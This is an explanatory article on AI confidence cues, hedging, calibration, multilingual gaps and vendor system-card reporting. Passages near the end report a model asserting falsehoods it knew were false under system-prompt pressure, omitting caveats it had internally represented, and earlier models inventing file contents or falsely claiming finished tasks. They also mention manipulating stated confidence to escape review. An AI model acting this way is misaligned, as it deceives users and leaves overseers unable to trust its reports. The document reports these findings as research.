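If these rates held generally, adding a first-person hedge to a group of answers would improve decisions only if fewer than about 74% of them were right. For an impersonal hedge, the limit would be about 57%. These limits are rough because they come from an exploratory analysis, but they show why an application shouldn't hedge everything. For example, adding a first-person hedge to answers that are right 90% of the time would lower decision accuracy by about 2 points.

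Even when the AI hedged in the first person, people who used it did no better than people without it. Unhedged AI answers raised people's accuracy from 78% to 89% on questions the AI got right, but lowered it from 65% to 33% on questions the AI got wrong. At these rates, unhedged answers would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were right more than about 75% of the time.

### Matching the words to the estimate

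Hedges should be more useful when they appear mainly on doubtful answers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) studied how well readers can judge a model's answers from its wording. Each of the 301 participants saw 40 answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each answer was right. They could read the model's explanation but not see its confidence, which the researchers measured from token probabilities.

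When people read the models' usual explanations, their estimates of whether the answers were right had AUROCs of about 0.59 to 0.60, not far above chance. The models' measured confidence in the same answers had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78. People's estimates were also less well calibrated than the models' confidence, and were mostly too high on multiple-choice questions. The models' confidence therefore contained useful information that people didn't get from the explanations.

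In a second experiment, the explanations expressed three levels of certainty ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure") and came in three lengths. The shortest contained only the answer and a statement of certainty. For GPT-3.5, these typically had nine words, and long explanations had 115. People's confidence in the answer rose with each level of certainty. It also rose with length, although longer explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest. Adding a paragraph of reasoning to a doubtful answer could therefore reverse some of the drop in confidence that a statement of doubt produces.

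The researchers then estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's confidence by keeping only the ratings for which the two happened to fit, such as "I am not sure" with low measured confidence. In these ratings, people's estimates were better calibrated than with the usual explanations and better separated right answers from wrong ones. The wording participants saw was not chosen to match the model's confidence, although a press release from UC Irvine (2025) gives the impression that it was. The experiment therefore couldn't show how people would respond to a system whose wording they had learned to rely on.

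People's decisions didn't improve along with their beliefs. On the multiple-choice questions, people also chose their own answer after reading the AI's, and they were no more accurate in the matched cases. Few of them knew enough to replace a doubtful answer with a right one. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, they kept the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they changed it, their new answer was right 33% of the time, while the AI's answer to the same questions was right 39% of the time. Knowing which answers are doubtful is more useful to someone who can look them up or leave the question unanswered.

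### Scores for words, steps and whole answers

A single hedge can't show which claim in an answer is doubtful. More detailed displays can, but they may also change behaviour in unwanted ways. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard yes-or-no medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, four of them right and four wrong. Participants could open links in the answer or search the web. Most had a university degree, and none worked in medicine. The researchers divided them into four groups of 48:

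- One group saw the answer with no measure of uncertainty.
- Another saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, which the model had stated itself.
- A third saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score.
- The last saw individual words shaded red, with darker shading for words that had lower token probabilities.

| Display | Agreed with the AI | Confidence in own answer (1–5) | Final answer right |
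|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| One score for the whole answer | 65.7% | 4.09 | 61.7% |
| A score for each step | 66.9% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| Shading on words | 73.0% | 4.16 | 64.8% |

Only the word shading significantly changed agreement with the AI, raising it by about 6 points both when the AI was right (from 83% to 89%) and when it was wrong (from 52% to 57%). The effects on accuracy therefore roughly cancelled out. A table in the same paper gives a larger rise for wrong answers, from 47% to 58%. People may have taken unshaded words as confirmed, although token probabilities don't measure truth.

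The step scores reduced checking instead. People clicked a link for 32% of answers, compared with 56% without a display, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. They agreed with the AI no more often than before. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people substituted the scores for checking outside sources. One participant said there was no need to verify the answer because the AI had already summarised the key information.

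The same study also suggests that step scores may have helped people choose which answers to check. People who saw the scores used search to check 16% of the AI's right answers and 34% of its wrong ones, while the rates for people with no display did not differ significantly. The searches skipped by people who saw scores therefore seem to have been mostly for answers that were already right. But they checked wrong answers only about as often as people without a display checked answers overall, which may explain why they didn't catch more errors.

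Both the step scores and the whole-answer score made people less confident in their own answers. That could help people who are too sure of themselves, but none of the displays significantly changed accuracy, though a modest effect could easily go undetected in groups of 48. The displays also differed in appearance and in how the researchers obtained the scores, so the results can't isolate the effect of the level of detail.

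Highlighting looked more promising in a study where the scores were accurate. *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 208 people in total. In the first, IBM employees saw an answer about Beyoncé's films, a source text, and several ways of marking how well each part of the answer agreed with the source. About half the information in the answer was false, and the researchers set the scores by hand. Participants preferred a version that coloured every phrase on a scale from red to green. They found it easier to check than the plain answer, and they trusted the system more.

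A system that points out its own errors is more useful than one that doesn't, so it makes sense that marking the errors in a half-false answer raises trust. But the trust ratings don't show whether people would accept the true parts and reject the false ones, because participants didn't have to make any decisions. Participants also always saw the unmarked version first, so some of the increase in trust may have come from familiarity with the text.

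Highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer can also make people too cautious. In an experiment by Bo and colleagues, cited in *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), such highlighting reduced overreliance but made people more likely to reject correct answers.

### What readers think "confidence" means

Even an accurate score can mislead if readers don't know what it measures. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight regular AI users aged 16 to 29, and showed them designs with labels such as "high confidence" and percentages such as 85%. The participants gave several different explanations of the score:

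- the chance that the answer is right;
- the share of the answer that is accurate;
- the share of the answer that comes from the cited source;
- a sign that the AI has already checked the answer.

Some people switched between these meanings during the interview. The meaning someone has in mind can affect what they check. Someone who thinks the AI has already checked an answer has little reason to check it again, while someone who reads 85% confidence as meaning that 85% of the answer is accurate may look for an error in an answer that is entirely right. People also disagree about what probability words mean, but the people interviewed disagreed about what the number measured.

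Most interviewees preferred percentages to labels, and many wanted to know how the system calculated the score. They generally treated confidence as a reason to look at the evidence, not as evidence itself. Similarly, when Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI at least monthly, looking up information online and reading the AI's sources were among the most common ways of checking an answer, while asking the AI for its confidence was among the least common. Yet 79% said it would be important to know when an AI was unsure about health or medical advice, compared with 59% for everyday information.

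They then ran an experiment with 5,151 people, each of whom saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer. The question was about caring for a snake plant, calculating an acceleration or taking a blood pressure drug. The answer was either right or seriously wrong; one wrong answer gave a starting dose of the drug five times too high. Some people saw no indicator. The others saw a confidence label, a more prominent confidence bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or source icons with wording that suggested high or low confidence.

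People rated an answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on average when it came with a high-confidence cue and 3.62 when it came with a low-confidence cue. Right and wrong answers also averaged 3.77 and 3.62, so the cue affected people's beliefs about as much as the answer's correctness did, though neither effect was large. This comparison doesn't include answers without a cue, so it can't show how much high-confidence cues raised ratings and how much low-confidence cues lowered them.

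The differences between types of indicator were also small. Before people learned whether the answer was right, confidence labels produced the highest average trust and percentages the lowest, even though most interviewees had preferred percentages. Trust ratings often didn't differ between answers with an indicator and answers without one. People trusted the medical answers less than the others whatever indicator they saw.

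The researchers then told participants whether the answer was right. Differences between the indicators disappeared, and correctness became far more important. On the five-point scale, trust rose by an average of 0.45 when the answer was right and fell by 1.42 when it was wrong. It fell most after a wrong answer with high confidence. This may be partly because the high-confidence cue had already raised trust, so the larger drop doesn't necessarily mean that people ended up trusting the system less.

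Warren and colleagues conclude that stating too little confidence may be safer than stating too much. That seems reasonable if the main aim is to avoid a sudden loss of trust. But if the application understates its confidence too often, people may reject good answers or waste time checking them. This experiment didn't measure either effect.

### Why do the results differ?

The main experiments tested different things, as the table shows.

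| Cue | Relation to whether the answer was right | Share of AI answers that were right | Could users look things up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person and impersonal hedges | None (random) | 50% | Yes |
| Three levels of certainty, in the matched cases | Followed the model's measured confidence | 50–63% | Not part of the task |
| Scores for answers, steps or words | Depended on the model's uncorrected estimates | 50% | Yes |
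| Confidence cues on a screenshot | None (random) | About 50% | Not part of the task |

Accurate estimates give users a better chance of rejecting only the wrong answers, as the small test of LACIE's tone training suggested. Kim and colleagues also cite a music recommendation study by Radensky and colleagues in which accurate confidence signals increased trust the most without encouraging overreliance. By contrast, Villavicencio and colleagues left their confidence scores uncorrected to reflect what current systems might show, and they warn that such scores are often too high.

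Random hedges improved decisions while the model's own scores didn't, and the quality of the estimates can't explain this. The random hedges always expressed doubt, and they replaced the first word of the answer, where they were hard to miss. A score can also reassure readers, even when the answer is wrong. The two experiments used similar medical questions, and accuracy without a cue was nearly the same (64% and 66%), so the form of the cue probably explains some of the difference. The participants also differed. Most people in the second group had degrees, and many already distrusted AI answers, so a warning could change their decisions less.

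Users with a search engine can replace a doubtful answer instead of just doubting it. This probably helps explain why hedges improved decisions in Kim's experiment, while Steyvers and colleagues found that beliefs improved but decisions did not. Searching doesn't always help, though. One participant in the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues reported checking carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half the questions right.

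The tasks also gave people different reasons to be careful. Someone rating a screenshot loses nothing by trusting a wrong answer, unlike a patient deciding on a dose. In the film experiments, even a 10-cent penalty made people ask for the AI's advice less often, though it didn't restore their willingness to say "I don't know". None of these experiments tested people's own medical, legal or financial decisions.

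Feedback could matter more than any of this in everyday use. People who learn how often "80% confident" answers are right can adjust for a score that is always too high, or ignore one that is useless. In the experiments with several questions, people weren't told after each answer whether the AI had been right. Warren and colleagues did reveal whether an answer was right, but only once. So these results mainly describe people's first reactions to a confidence cue.

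### Who has benefited so far?

The clearest benefit was among crowdworkers answering hard medical questions, where those who saw first-person hedges made better decisions than those who saw the same AI without hedges. But they could search the web, and the AI was wrong half the time. A hospital or company with a more accurate system can't assume the same gain, because there would be fewer errors to prevent.

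For people without specialist knowledge, wording matched to the model's confidence can also improve their sense of which answers to doubt. The evidence for this comes from selected ratings of older models, and the wording didn't improve people's decisions. It would be most useful in an application that makes it easy to act on the doubt, for example by linking a hedged claim to the source passage that would confirm or refute it. Participants in Warren's interviews similarly preferred short excerpts to bare links, because an excerpt let them see exactly which part of the answer came from the source.

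## What risks come from stated confidence and unseen adjustments?

In the screenshot experiment by Warren and colleagues, confidence cues changed what people believed even though the cues were unrelated to whether the answer was right. An error in the confidence estimate can therefore lead users to trust wrong answers or doubt right ones. When an application adjusts an answer without telling the user, the user gets no confidence cue.

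### A score tested on one task and shown on another

A confidence score can be well calibrated on a developer's test questions but badly calibrated on users' questions. One reason is that the two sets of questions can differ in difficulty. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 11 models and found that they were overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest. A developer who corrects the scores using easy questions would therefore raise them, worsening the overconfidence on hard questions.

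Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, measured how often such corrections make scores worse. Language models estimated the probability that other models' answers were right in eight kinds of task, from school maths to summarising. The researchers then fitted a correction on one task and applied it to another. Platt scaling, which multiplies the log-odds of each score by one fitted number and adds another, worsened the Brier score in 34% of 448 transfers. Temperature scaling, which only divides the log-odds by a fitted number, did so in 13%.

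Platt scaling may do worse because the constant it adds can carry the first task's average accuracy over to a new task. In a fifth of the fits, it gave nearly the same confidence to every answer, whatever the original score, which doesn't help on a task with a different accuracy.

The remedy is to fit the correction on labelled examples from the new task. With 16 examples, the share of harmful corrections fell to 12% for Platt scaling and 9% for temperature scaling. These models had 1 to 7 billion parameters. In a smaller test with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Platt scaling fitted on another task also made the scores worse on average, while fitting it on 16 examples from the new task improved them.

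Afrin and Shihab also prove that no correction is guaranteed to work on a new task unless the developer has labels from that task or assumes something about how the tasks are related. Suppose every answer in the new task gets the same score, and either a quarter or three-quarters of the answers are right. Without labels, the application cannot tell which, so it must state the same confidence in both cases, and in one of them it will be wrong by at least 25 percentage points.

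Estimates from a model's activations have a similar weakness. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) found that classifiers trained on activations didn't consistently work in a different domain, and *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found no reliable transfer between factual recall, logic and maths. But *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) found that a separately trained confidence model stayed well calibrated when moved from maths to factual questions. A developer therefore needs labelled examples to know whether transfer has worked.

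Meyer and colleagues warn that showing users a score outside the domain where it was tested can falsely reassure them. This is a reasonable inference from evidence that scores transfer badly and that people respond to them, but none of the user experiments described above tested it directly.

### Confidence works better in some languages

The same problem can affect some groups of users more than others. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) compared English with 16 African languages, using professional translations of the same multiple-choice exam questions. Across seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages.

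Grimbly measured how many African-language questions each model could answer without exceeding its error rate from answering every question in English. Even with the best confidence threshold chosen in hindsight, the models could answer only 7.6% of them. Recalibration doesn't help, because it changes the scores without changing the order of the answers. An application therefore has to give speakers of these languages either more errors or far fewer answers.

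It is less clear whether the models' confidence is worse in these languages or the questions are harder for them. When Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions, so that accuracy matched the African languages, the gap in AUROC almost disappeared. When the comparison instead used questions of equal difficulty in English, most of the gap remained, but the models were still less accurate in the African languages. Users are badly served in either case, though the cause matters to researchers trying to fix the problem.

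Better-resourced languages show smaller differences. In the seven-language study by Terranova and colleagues, calibration was better in English than in every other language except French, where the difference wasn't significant. Calibration still differed by language after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

Training may be part of the cause. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that training models to follow instructions made them more confident in low-resource languages without making them more accurate, even when the training data didn't include those languages. The researchers suggest label smoothing, which trains a model to put slightly less than 100% probability on the expected output.

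### Readers rely on the same wording differently

Equally good estimates could still have different effects in different languages, because people's responses to hedges vary by language. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) had three models answer exam questions with an expression of certainty or doubt. They then recruited 45 bilingual speakers for each language paired with English. Participants saw a hard geography question and only the start of an AI's response, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer.

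The table shows the results for strong expressions of certainty. The last row is the product of the first two and estimates how often someone would rely on a wrong answer when GPT-4o sounds certain.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's answer was wrong | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| People relied on the AI | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| Estimated reliance on wrong answers | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

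The Japanese estimate is about 1.6 times the English one. GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese than in English, as Japanese speakers tend to, but participants also relied more on hedged answers in Japanese. A developer who simply translated English hedges would probably give Japanese users too weak a warning.

The estimate combines two separate experiments and assumes that people are as likely to rely on a wrong answer as on a right one. It also leaves out how often the model sounds certain in each language. The models are from 2024, so the error rates are out of date, but the differences between readers may well persist.

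### One threshold can treat groups unequally

A single confidence threshold can also give some groups more help than others. Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, tested a system on questions in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. The system sent the lowest-confidence half of the questions from a small model to a larger one. The share sent on differed between languages by 3 to 30 percentage points, depending on the models and the task.

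The system often passed a smaller share of questions to the larger model in English than in the other languages, on average 44% compared with 51% to 53%. That isn't necessarily unfair, since English answers were still the most accurate overall. Passing on an equal share in each language raised accuracy by 1.4 points in English and lowered it by 0.3 to 0.6 points in the others. This had little effect on overall accuracy but widened English's lead. All the models were small, with 1 to 4 billion parameters.

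A threshold that controls the average error rate can fail in a similar way. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) found that a single threshold exceeded its error limit in up to 47% of trials when the mix of question groups changed. Setting separate thresholds for subjects and levels of difficulty prevented this for two models on school science questions, but the share of questions the models answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points.

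Separate thresholds also need enough test questions from each group. Even if a model makes no errors on a group, it takes 29 answers to show with 95% confidence that its error rate there is below 10%. To have 95% confidence in that result for five groups at once, it takes 44 per group. Rare languages and specialist subjects are the least likely to have that much labelled data.

*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) argues that abstaining when uncertain can widen gaps between groups. Uncertainty is often concentrated in groups under-represented in the data, so their members get fewer AI answers and depend more on whatever replaces those answers. If this difference follows a legally protected characteristic, it may count as discrimination. Developers can measure whether uncertainty is concentrated in this way, though how a court would treat a chatbot's confidence threshold is open to legal argument.

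Models can also treat users differently because of how those users describe themselves. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) found that models answered less accurately for users described as less educated or less fluent in English, and a Claude model of the time withheld information from less educated users more often. Those models are old, but a developer can easily repeat the test by asking the same questions with different user descriptions and comparing errors and refusals.

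### Stated confidence can be manipulated

Harmless changes in wording can greatly change a model's stated confidence. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, asked nine models how confident they were in their answers, wording the question seven ways while keeping each answer fixed. For one of GPT-4o's answers, about a children's television series, the stated confidence ranged from 5% to 95%. A separately trained classifier's estimate for the same answer ranged from 28% to 32% when the researchers reworded its prompt.

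Of the five methods tested, stated confidence was on average the most sensitive to wording. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers reworded only the instruction to answer for the other methods, but for stated confidence they also changed the scale, for example from percentages to phrases. An estimate also needs to change when the meaning of the answer changes, and the trained classifier responded less to such changes than token probabilities did.

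Developers can address ordinary rewording by keeping the confidence prompt the same and retesting the score whenever that prompt changes. Deliberate manipulation is harder to prevent. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that small, deliberate changes to a prompt could seriously distort the confidence models stated.

This matters most when the score is used to decide something, such as whether a person reviews the answer. Someone who wants to avoid review then has a reason to raise the score. A separate estimator might be harder to influence, but Xia and colleagues tested only harmless changes. A sensible precaution is to review a random sample of high-confidence answers in addition to the doubtful ones.

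### Caution that tells the user nothing

If a model adds "I may be wrong" to every answer, the warning is always true but doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. It may still help the model's maker, who can point to it after any error. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* notes that hedging helps human speakers avoid social consequences and preserve their credibility. One could argue from incentives that companies hedge for the same reason, but the paper doesn't test this.

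The harm from misplaced hedges is better documented. In an experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), people accepted or rejected an AI's contributions to a shared task. When the researchers hedged all the incorrect contributions and none of the correct ones, acceptance of the incorrect ones fell from 59% to 34%, with little change for the correct ones. When the AI chose where to hedge, 69% of its hedges were on errors. Acceptance of the correct contributions it hedged fell from 87% to 49%. The overall effects of the AI's own hedges weren't statistically significant, so the size of this drop is uncertain.

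Models can also hedge too little, and their hedges can be a poor signal of whether an answer is right. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, gave five open models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and a version missing a key detail, without asking them to express doubt. Three-quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64% against 40%), but the wording separated right answers from wrong ones only weakly, with an AUROC of 0.56.

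*Identifying Influences on Language Model Trustworthiness* (Xia, 2026) offers one possible explanation. It traced models' expressions of confidence to influential training examples, and the results suggest that models may learn to sound certain from generic phrases rather than from evidence about the question.

Models sometimes abstain because of how the prompt is written. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), models chose "Unknown" for certain questions when the prompt offered it. Without that option, they got about 66% of the same questions right, compared with 50% for guessing. When asked why they had abstained, they answered at least 94.6% of the time that the question had no answer.

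A developer can detect empty hedges by comparing error rates for answers with and without them. If the rates are nearly the same, the hedges don't help users judge which answers are more likely to be wrong. The "Unknown" experiment also suggests that "I can't answer this reliably" is a safer refusal than "this question has no answer," unless something other than the model's own explanation supports the claim that no answer exists.

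### Adjustments the user can't see

Suppose two people ask the rodeo question and both get the answer "Idaho". The model drafted "Idaho" for the first person, with 80% confidence. For the second, it drafted "Wyoming", searched the web and switched to "Idaho", also with 80% confidence. If both estimates are calibrated, the two answers are equally likely to be right. But the second answer depends on a web page, which the user could check if the application showed it. The second estimate may also be less reliable if the developer tested the estimation method only on answers given without a search.

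Silently deleting claims is riskier. Suppose someone asks which medicines to avoid while taking a certain drug, and the application removes one from the list because the model is only 60% sure it belongs there. The user is likely to assume that the list is complete and that the missing medicine is safe. Limiting false claims doesn't prevent this harm, because every claim left on the list may be true.

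The case for disclosing such changes still rests mostly on argument, with some evidence from related situations. Sadi and colleagues gave models incomplete questions, such as "Of which tribe was this chief?" without the name Geronimo. The models asked for clarification or declined about a third of the time. When they answered, they were wrong 52% of the time. Only 5.7% of the answers stated an assumption or mentioned the missing detail, so users couldn't tell from the rest that the model had filled a gap.

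People may also accept choices that an AI makes for them. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) cites a randomised study by Herdağdelen and colleagues in which expert data analysts followed their AI agent's randomly assigned preferences in 86% of choices about how to design an analysis. The study didn't concern confidence or hidden corrections.

A model's description of its work may be a poor form of disclosure. Zhang and Coston asked models to write code that predicts risk, using records in which past decisions had affected the outcomes. In 57% of the newest models' responses about child welfare, the text acknowledged this problem but the code didn't deal with it. A notice about an adjustment should therefore come from the application's record of what it did.

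Disclosure also has drawbacks. Every notice makes the answer longer, and Steyvers and colleagues found that extra length alone can make people more confident in an answer. If an application reports every recheck, users may also stop reading the notices that matter.

A reasonable compromise is to disclose an adjustment when it could change what the user does next. For example, an application should indicate when it has left doubtful items out of a list, and show the source when a search has replaced the draft answer. There is less need to disclose that a stronger model confirmed the first answer, so that could go in a log that users can open. No experiment described here has tested this rule.

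### Would users leave an assistant that says "I don't know"?

A company might avoid letting its assistant decline questions because it fears losing customers. Declining is a visible failure, but a guess looks helpful and is sometimes right. Users who can't tell the good guesses from the bad may prefer an assistant that always answers.

Some indirect evidence supports this. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, first-person hedges made people less keen to use the system. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) traced models' overconfident wording to training on human preferences, and found that raters were biased against text that expressed uncertainty. Neither result shows that users would leave.

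One reply is that rating a single response differs from using an assistant for months, because a regular user has time to discover its mistakes. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, learning that an answer was wrong lowered trust about three times as much as learning that it was right raised it. At those rates, answers would need to be right about 76% of the time to keep average trust steady. If abstaining left trust unchanged, an assistant would keep more trust by withholding answers with a lower chance of being right, but the experiment didn't measure how abstaining affects trust.

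This reply applies only to errors that users discover. Someone whose code crashes knows the answer was wrong, but someone who repeats a false date may never find out, and so has no reason to switch. Commercial pressure should therefore discourage visible errors more than hidden ones, even though users most need warnings about hidden errors.

Another reply is that a cautious assistant can search or give a broader answer instead of saying "I don't know". Customers' needs also differ, so a law firm may pay for fewer errors even if it gets fewer answers, while someone looking for gift ideas may not mind them. A company could test the commercial argument by randomly giving users different abstention thresholds and tracking who comes back. It would also need to check the answers for accuracy, because users might return most often to the version that misleads them.

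## What do deployed assistants do when they are unsure?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both told their models in writing to admit doubt. OpenAI does this in the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. In the February 2025 edition, it ranked five outcomes from best to worst:

1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

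The order alone doesn't tell a model when to hedge. Suppose these outcomes are worth 1, 0.7, 0, −1 and −3 points. The values are invented, but they follow OpenAI's order. If an answer has a chance p of being right, the expected scores are

plain answer: p − 3(1 − p)

hedged answer: 0.7p − (1 − p)

With these values, the model should decline when p is below 59%, hedge between 59% and 87%, and answer plainly above 87%. If a confident error instead loses only 1.25 points, it is still the worst outcome, so the ranking is the same, but hedging is never the best choice. The model should then answer plainly above 56% and decline below it. Two models could therefore follow the same ranking even though one hedges often and the other never does.

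Anthropic trains its Claude models to follow a document it calls a constitution. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and open about its confidence. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, lists calibration as one part of the honesty Anthropic looked for, and defines it as expressing appropriate uncertainty and not guessing when confidence is low.

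OpenAI's ranking depends on whether the answer turns out to be right, while Anthropic's standard depends on whether the wording fits what the model believes. A model could therefore meet Anthropic's standard and still give many confident wrong answers.

Google's public statements are less specific. Google Cloud warns users of its Gemini products that the models can be overconfident in unusual cases and may lack grounding in real-world knowledge. A spokesperson told Mashable that Google aims to train models to give objective, direct responses without flattery. A model could follow that aim whether or not it ever expressed doubt.

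### Fewer errors in ChatGPT

Developers publish the results of their own tests in reports called system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) is the card for an August update to the models behind ChatGPT. It covers factual errors on three sets of prompts:

- conversations typical of those in which ChatGPT users ask for a lot of facts;
- conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model;
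- difficult medical, legal and financial questions.

A grading model with web access looked for errors, and OpenAI calculated the share of claims that were wrong and the share of responses with at least one wrong claim. GPT-5.6 Sol's error rates were roughly 60% lower than those of GPT-5.5 Instant on all three sets of prompts. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna reduced errors by over 60% on the medical, legal and financial questions and by roughly 30% on the other two sets. OpenAI chose prompts on which errors were likely, so the error rates don't describe everyday use.

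This is a large improvement, but it doesn't show that the models have got better at knowing when they are wrong. Errors could have fallen because the models knew more, searched better or left out doubtful claims. OpenAI gives no abstention rate or calibration figure in its chapter on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), so readers can't tell which of these reasons apply. The error rates also don't show whether the remaining wrong claims were hedged, although OpenAI ranks a hedged error as less bad than a confident one.

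An older chart gives one more useful number. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* compares two GPT-5 models with their predecessors and includes the number of correct claims in each response:

| Model | Claims that were wrong | Responses with a major wrong claim | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
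| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

These figures imply about 1.0 wrong claims per response for GPT-4o and 0.6 for gpt-5-main. The newer model therefore gave about 2.4 fewer correct claims for every wrong one it avoided. For gpt-5-thinking compared with o3, the loss was only about 0.6 correct claims for every wrong one avoided. Some of the missing correct claims may have been padding, but only the last column shows that the newer models also gave fewer correct claims per response.

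OpenAI has since released stronger models. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has about a page on hallucinations, with a single sub-heading on cases that users had flagged. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has the same sub-heading. In *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*, OpenAI credits Astra with state-of-the-art factuality, which is a claim about how often the model is right. A model could lead on factuality and still sound equally sure of every answer.

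### How often Claude declines

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, includes results on AA-Omniscience, a test with questions on 41 topics. The model has to answer from memory, without a search tool. It earns 1 point for a right answer, loses 1 for a wrong answer, and gets 0 for abstaining.

Mythos 5.1 had a net score of 0.57 per question. If it never abstained, it got 78.5% of the questions right and 21.5% wrong. Any abstentions would lower both percentages by the same amount, so it got at most 21.5% of all the questions wrong. Its score would therefore still be positive with a penalty of 3 for each error. With a penalty of 9, its score would be positive only if it got fewer than about 7% of the questions wrong.

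Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than the earlier Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. These roughly cancelled out, leaving its net score slightly lower, by an amount within the margin of error. A user who thinks an error does more harm than a right answer does good would be better off with Mythos 5, at least for questions like these. In the Claude app, a search tool could change the comparison.

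These results are more useful than an accuracy figure, and they follow the kind of scoring that Kalai and colleagues recommended. But a count of right, wrong and abstained answers has no category for hedged ones. Anthropic's section on honesty and hallucinations also doesn't include a test of calibration, even though the company asks Claude to be calibrated.

### When the model leaves out its doubts

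Other tests in Anthropic's card suggest that Claude's wording doesn't always reflect what the model has worked out. One of them, MASK, measures whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 did so more often than other recent Claude models. When a system prompt (the hidden instructions from whoever runs the application) called for it, the model would write that the moon landing was faked. In its reasoning, it identified the claim as false but judged the request low-harm.

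This is a different problem from overconfidence. A better estimate of correctness wouldn't help, because the model had already identified the statement as false.

Anthropic also looked for thoughts that the model didn't write down, using a tool that describes a model's activations in ordinary language. A Claude-based investigator compared these descriptions with the model's responses. In one pattern, the descriptions presented a caveat as important, but the model's answer left it out. Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged the conversations as concerning, and most came from an early version of the model, so they don't show how common the pattern is. The descriptions could also misrepresent the activations. If they are accurate, some answers lack a hedge even though the model's activations already represented the doubt.

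Assistants can also hedge too much. Anthropic also scored refusals and excessive hedging on sensitive social and political topics in roughly 4,100 simulated investigations of each model. Mythos 5.1 was broadly similar to other recent models on this measure. It was less likely than earlier models to invent the contents of files or to claim that it had finished a task when it hadn't.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which people used the next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, on demanding scientific tasks. Of the 16 participants working on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without it. Yet Anthropic judged the model "poorly calibrated" about how new an idea was and which technical details mattered; for instance, it overestimated the novelty of small changes to existing work.

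That is a judgement about the model's advice, not an expected calibration error (ECE), so it isn't comparable with the figures from question-answering tests. But it does show a limit of those tests. A researcher who asks whether an idea is worth pursuing needs a model that is well calibrated about novelty, and a model that scores well on factual questions may not be.

### What Google reports about Gemini

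Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro answered 72.1% of questions correctly on SimpleQA Verified, compared with 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On FACTS, a suite of factuality tests, Gemini 3 Pro scored 68.8%, the highest of the models tested. Its error rate was 55% lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's on the part of FACTS that involves search, and 35% lower on the part that tests what a model knows without search.

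With an accuracy of 72.1%, the model either got wrong or declined to answer the other 27.9% of questions, and the difference matters to users. In tests by Kalai and colleagues on the original SimpleQA, Gemini 3 Pro gave about 2.5 right answers for each wrong one. If the same ratio held on the newer version, nearly all of the 27.9% would be errors. This is only a rough check because the two question sets aren't identical.

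Mashable asked Google why Gemini's system cards lack hallucination data. A Google spokesperson replied that the company takes a rigorous approach to measuring helpfulness, tone and sycophancy, and that improving factuality is an ongoing scientific effort. Users cannot learn from this reply how often Gemini is wrong or how often it declines to answer. Google's scores for Gemini 3 Pro are out of date as a guide to its best model, since Google DeepMind's *Model cards* now includes an entry for Gemini 4 Argon, updated in October 2026.

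### The same question every day for ten weeks

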